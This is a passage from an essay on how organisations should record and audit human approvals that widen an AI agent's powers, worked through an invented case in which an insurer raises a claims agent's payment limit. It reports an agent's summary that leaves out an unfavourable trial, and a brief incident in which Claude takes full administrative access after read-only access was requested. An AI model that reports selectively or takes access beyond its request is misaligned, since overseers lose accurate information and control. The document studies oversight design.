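A programmer who lets Codex download a library and a board that sells a company are both answering a request, but their decisions need very different records. A single action has its own file, while a standing rule can decide thousands of future cases, as Cigna's list did.

The cases also differ in how much time is available and how much is lost by waiting. A developer who takes an hour to answer a prompt loses an hour of the agent's work. The insurer could take six weeks to review the new limit and lose little, because its staff already handle the larger claims. A short review is therefore more suspicious in the insurer's case.

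Reversibility is easy to misjudge because a company may be able to withdraw a grant but not undo what the agent did under it. The insurer can lower a limit in a minute, yet it may never recover $18,000 from a fraudster. The approver should ask whether the company could undo the worst action the grant allows. Shi and DiFranzo similarly point out that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late to be consent.

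### A record, field by field

The record below combines elements of the eight cases and several recent proposals. It isn't an existing standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Field | Who writes it | Latest moment | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties and powers | The identity system, with the rule that empowers the approver | On receipt of the request | Entitled |
| Scope and expiry | The approver, in the final text of the grant | Before the grant takes effect | Authorised |
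| Evidence | The requester, with frozen copies | On submission | Informed |
| Sources | The system or team that holds each original | On submission | Informed |
| Conflicting evidence | Someone outside the requesting team | Before the approver opens the file | Informed |
| Interests | Each person involved; compliance staff check | Before the choice of approver | Entitled, if the rules bar conflicted approvers; informed |
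| Alternatives | The requester and whoever looked for contrary facts | Before the approver opens the file | Informed |
| Material actually shown | The approval software, outside the agent's control | As each item opens | Informed |
| Review time | The same software | At the decision | Informed |
| Reasons | The approver | Before the grant takes effect | Informed |
| Dissent | The person who disagrees | Before the decision, or with a late mark | Informed |
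| Conditions | The approver | Before the grant takes effect | Authorised |
| Later outcome | Someone outside the agent's team, from an independent record | On dates that the grant sets | Whether to keep the grant |

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) is the closest existing proposal. It says the record of a decision on an unsettled question should let a reader explain the decision, tell how far it extends, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from those four uses and argues for each question by removing its answer and checking which use fails.

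Two of the ten would improve almost any grant. One is what the decision does *not* establish, which matters because people read "accepted" as "true". The insurer's grant could state that a $25,000 limit is not a finding that the agent can assess injuries. The other is what has to stay true for the decision to hold. An agent's accuracy figures apply to a particular model, so the grant should lapse if the vendor replaces that model, even if the expiry date is months away. Brandes also asks where people can challenge a decision, and the insurer could include that among the conditions.

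For scope, the system in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) sets limits on the action, resource, time and any obligations before it issues the authority. The insurer should add a monthly limit on total payments, since a limit per claim doesn't restrict how many claims the agent pays. The approver also has to compare the scope with the purpose. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

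Dissent needs its own field because a final recommendation tends to hide it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives an example in which several agents discuss a proposed fix. The resulting record keeps the risk concern, the security warning and the dissenting views next to the recommendation. Its evidence of an approval also comes with a stated limitation that a recorded approval doesn't establish actual authorisation.

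Software can enforce only part of this. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 faulty versions, each with one defect. The original format check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and route of challenge were all empty. Stricter checks can catch empty fields and impossible dates, but a reader has to judge whether an answer is specific enough, and a false record can pass every check. Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, so the experiment shows what such checks can miss but not how often real records would fail.

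People may also write the record to look good. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. This is a reason to have software fill in the fields for timing and for what the approver opened. By default, one of Brandes' checks allows up to 24 hours between a decision and its record. That is too long for a claims agent, which could make dozens of payments in that time, so the approver's reasons should be on file before the new limit starts.

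### Smaller records for smaller requests

Nobody should fill in 13 fields before letting an agent run a test. Surapani and colleagues suggest capturing the full history of high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. An organisation could divide requests like this:

| Request | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| One action that is easy to undo, such as a test run | The exact action, the answer, who or what gave it, the time and the result, all logged automatically |
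| One action that is hard to undo or affects other people, such as a $12,000 payment | The same, plus the material shown, a one-line reason, known contrary facts and an independent record of the effect |
| A standing rule or a change of role | Every field |

The organisation needs a measure of harm to sort requests. Anthropic graded its flagged sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. A request's score should reflect the worst action the grant permits, so a rule that allows all Python commands would score far higher than the harmless script that prompted it.

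A developer who clicks "don't ask again" creates a standing rule but won't write a page to justify it. A sensible compromise is to let developers save narrow rules that expire at the end of the day with only an automatic record, and to require the full record for anything broader. OpenAI similarly recommends precise rules for Codex over broad ones such as "python", and says that if too many routine actions need review, a company should first change what the sandbox allows.

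The agent that makes a request shouldn't choose the request's category. It also shouldn't be able to get a lighter category by splitting a payment, so the software has to add up related actions before categorizing them.

### The insurer's record

Suppose the insurer had used the full record when its claims agent asked to raise its limit from $5,000 to $25,000. All the figures are invented, and a few differ from those used earlier for the same request.

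| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties and powers | The claims agent asks; the claims manager certifies the request; user 17, head of household claims, decides under the delegation schedule |
| Scope and expiry | Household claims up to $25,000 each, from 14:05 on 5 October 2026 to 31 March 2027; no monthly total |
| Evidence | No serious error in 400 past claims, all under $5,000; a forecast of savings |
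| Sources | The quality team drew the 400 claims at random; the agent wrote the summary |
| Conflicting evidence | The quality team's report on a supervised trial: 12 serious mistakes in 40 larger claims |
| Interests | User 17's bonus depends on handling costs; the fraud-score vendor charges per automated claim |
| Alternatives | A $10,000 limit; no change |
| Material actually shown | User 17 opened the summary and the forecast, but not the trial report; the whole file has 9,000 words |
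| Review time | 13:51 to 14:02, or 11 minutes |
| Reasons | "Excellent record over 400 claims. Approved as requested." |
| Dissent | On the last page of the trial report, the head of quality asks the insurer to wait |
| Conditions | A monthly accuracy report; no error rate at which the grant stops |
| Later outcome | By 4 November, 92 payments over $5,000, about $1 million in total; staff rechecked a random 20 and found serious mistakes in 5 |

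The record is fairly good, although the decision wasn't. The quality team supplied the contrary evidence in time, and the software recorded what user 17 opened. The agent's summary included the 400 clean claims but not the trial.

### What 400 clean claims are worth

A clean sample doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. Suppose the agent makes a serious error on a fraction *p* of claims, and that errors occur independently. The chance of seeing none in 400 claims is then (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

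*(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075*

A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of clean cases, gives the same answer here (3/400, or 0.75%). If the insurer receives 2,000 claims a month, up to 15 serious errors a month would be consistent with the clean sample. The true number may well be lower, but user 17 had no basis for assuming zero.

The calculation also assumes that the quality team would have found every serious error. If it finds only half of them, the bound doubles to 1.5%, or 30 errors a month. The file doesn't include a description of how the team checked the claims.

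A more serious problem is that all 400 claims were small. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 monthly claims fall under the old limit, so the new limit affects only the other 100. The trial is the only evidence in the file about these larger claims. Its error rate was 30%, with a plausible range of about 18% to 45%, which implies about 18 to 45 serious mistakes a month among them. The trial may have overstated the rate if the team picked difficult cases, but it is still much more relevant to this request than the larger sample of small claims.

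### Three verdicts

An auditor begins work on 5 November and turns each question into a claim that records could contradict. The possible verdicts are those Zhao defines.

| Question | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Every payment over $5,000 that the agent made from 5 October to 4 November fell within the grant | Supported |
| Entitled | User 17 had the power to set the agent's limit on 5 October | Undecidable |
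| Informed | User 17 had, and considered, the material information reasonably available | Contradicted |

To test the first claim, the auditor compares the agent's log with the bank's record of the only account the agent can pay from. Both list the same 92 payments. All are for household claims, none brings the total paid on a claim above $25,000, and all left the account after the grant took effect. The auditor's verdict assumes that user 17 had the power to issue the grant. If user 17 didn't, the payments weren't authorised.

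The answer depends on the delegation schedule, the document that lists what each manager may approve. The insurer has only the current version, dated 20 October, which lets the head of household claims set limits for agents. Somebody saved it over the old one. It doesn't show what user 17 was allowed to do two weeks earlier, and the insurer may have changed the schedule because of this request.

To answer the last question, the auditor starts with the review time. At 240 words a minute, 9,000 words take 37.5 minutes to read, but according to the log, user 17 spent 11. Even at the fastest speed in the Utah study, the file would take almost 14 minutes, and user 17 hadn't opened it before that day, so they didn't read the whole file.

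That alone doesn't make the decision uninformed, because an approver may rely on a good summary. But this summary left out the trial, which any reasonable approver would have wanted to know about and which was one click away. User 17 could still have heard about the trial in conversation, but says no when the auditor asks. From this answer and the unopened report, the auditor concludes that the decision was uninformed. The written reason is consistent with that conclusion, since it repeats the agent's best figure and doesn't mention larger claims.

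The auditor also unseals the results of the insurer's seeded requests. Over the past year, approvers in the department caught 6 of 40, or 15%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 29%. This is close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, although the tasks were very different. The 15% figure combines several approvers, so the auditor doesn't use it in the verdict on user 17, but it suggests that the insurer's problem isn't limited to one manager.

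The auditor leaves the outcomes until last, so that the five mistakes in the 20 rechecked payments can't influence the verdict on the October decision. They matter for what happens next. The report also lists the evidence that the insurer should look for:

- the delegation schedule in force on 5 October, perhaps from a backup or the minutes of the meeting that adopted it
- the method the quality team used to check the 400 claims, and its definition of a serious error
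- how the team chose the 40 claims for the trial, and what kinds of mistake the agent made
- results for the 72 larger payments that nobody has rechecked
- the fraud score's error rate on claims above $5,000

### What to do about the grant

The insurer should put the limit back to $5,000 the same day. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing information. Here the insurer should bear it, because it lost the schedule and can easily withdraw the grant. It can restore the limit without accusing user 17 of exceeding their powers.

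If the grant is withdrawn, people will have to sign off about 100 claims a month again. Suppose each claim takes half an hour at $60 an hour, for a total of $3,000 a month. Suppose also that a serious mistake costs $2,000 on average. At the trial's error rate, the agent would make 30 such mistakes a month, costing $60,000. Staff won't catch all of them, but if they caught only 15%, as approvers did with the seeded requests, they would save $9,000. Even at 7%, the bottom of the plausible range, they would save $4,200, which is more than the $3,000 that sign-off costs.

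Lowering the limit doesn't correct the payments already made. Staff should recheck the other 72, starting with the largest, and pay any customer who received too little. Recovering overpayments will be harder, particularly from customers who have already spent the money on repairs.

The agent can ask again once its developers have dealt with the mistakes in the trial. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on handling costs should decide, with the head of quality present. If the insurer's policy allows serious mistakes in at most 2% of claims, about 150 larger claims handled under supervision without a serious mistake would put the upper bound on the mistake rate at 2%, since 3/150 is 0.02. At 100 such claims a month, that takes about six weeks. With one serious mistake, the insurer would need roughly 240 claims to reach the same bound. The insurer has to choose the number of claims beforehand,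 because a team that keeps testing until it gets a clean run will eventually get one by luck.

A new grant should also stop automatically at a set monthly total or error rate. The insurer could begin with $10,000, the alternative that user 17's reasons didn't address, and include only the types of claim that the agent handled well under supervision.

The seeded results give the insurer a reason to look at other grants from the same department. It can't reopen every approval from the past year, so it should start with standing rules that are still in force, allow payments or messages outside the company, and have no expiry date.
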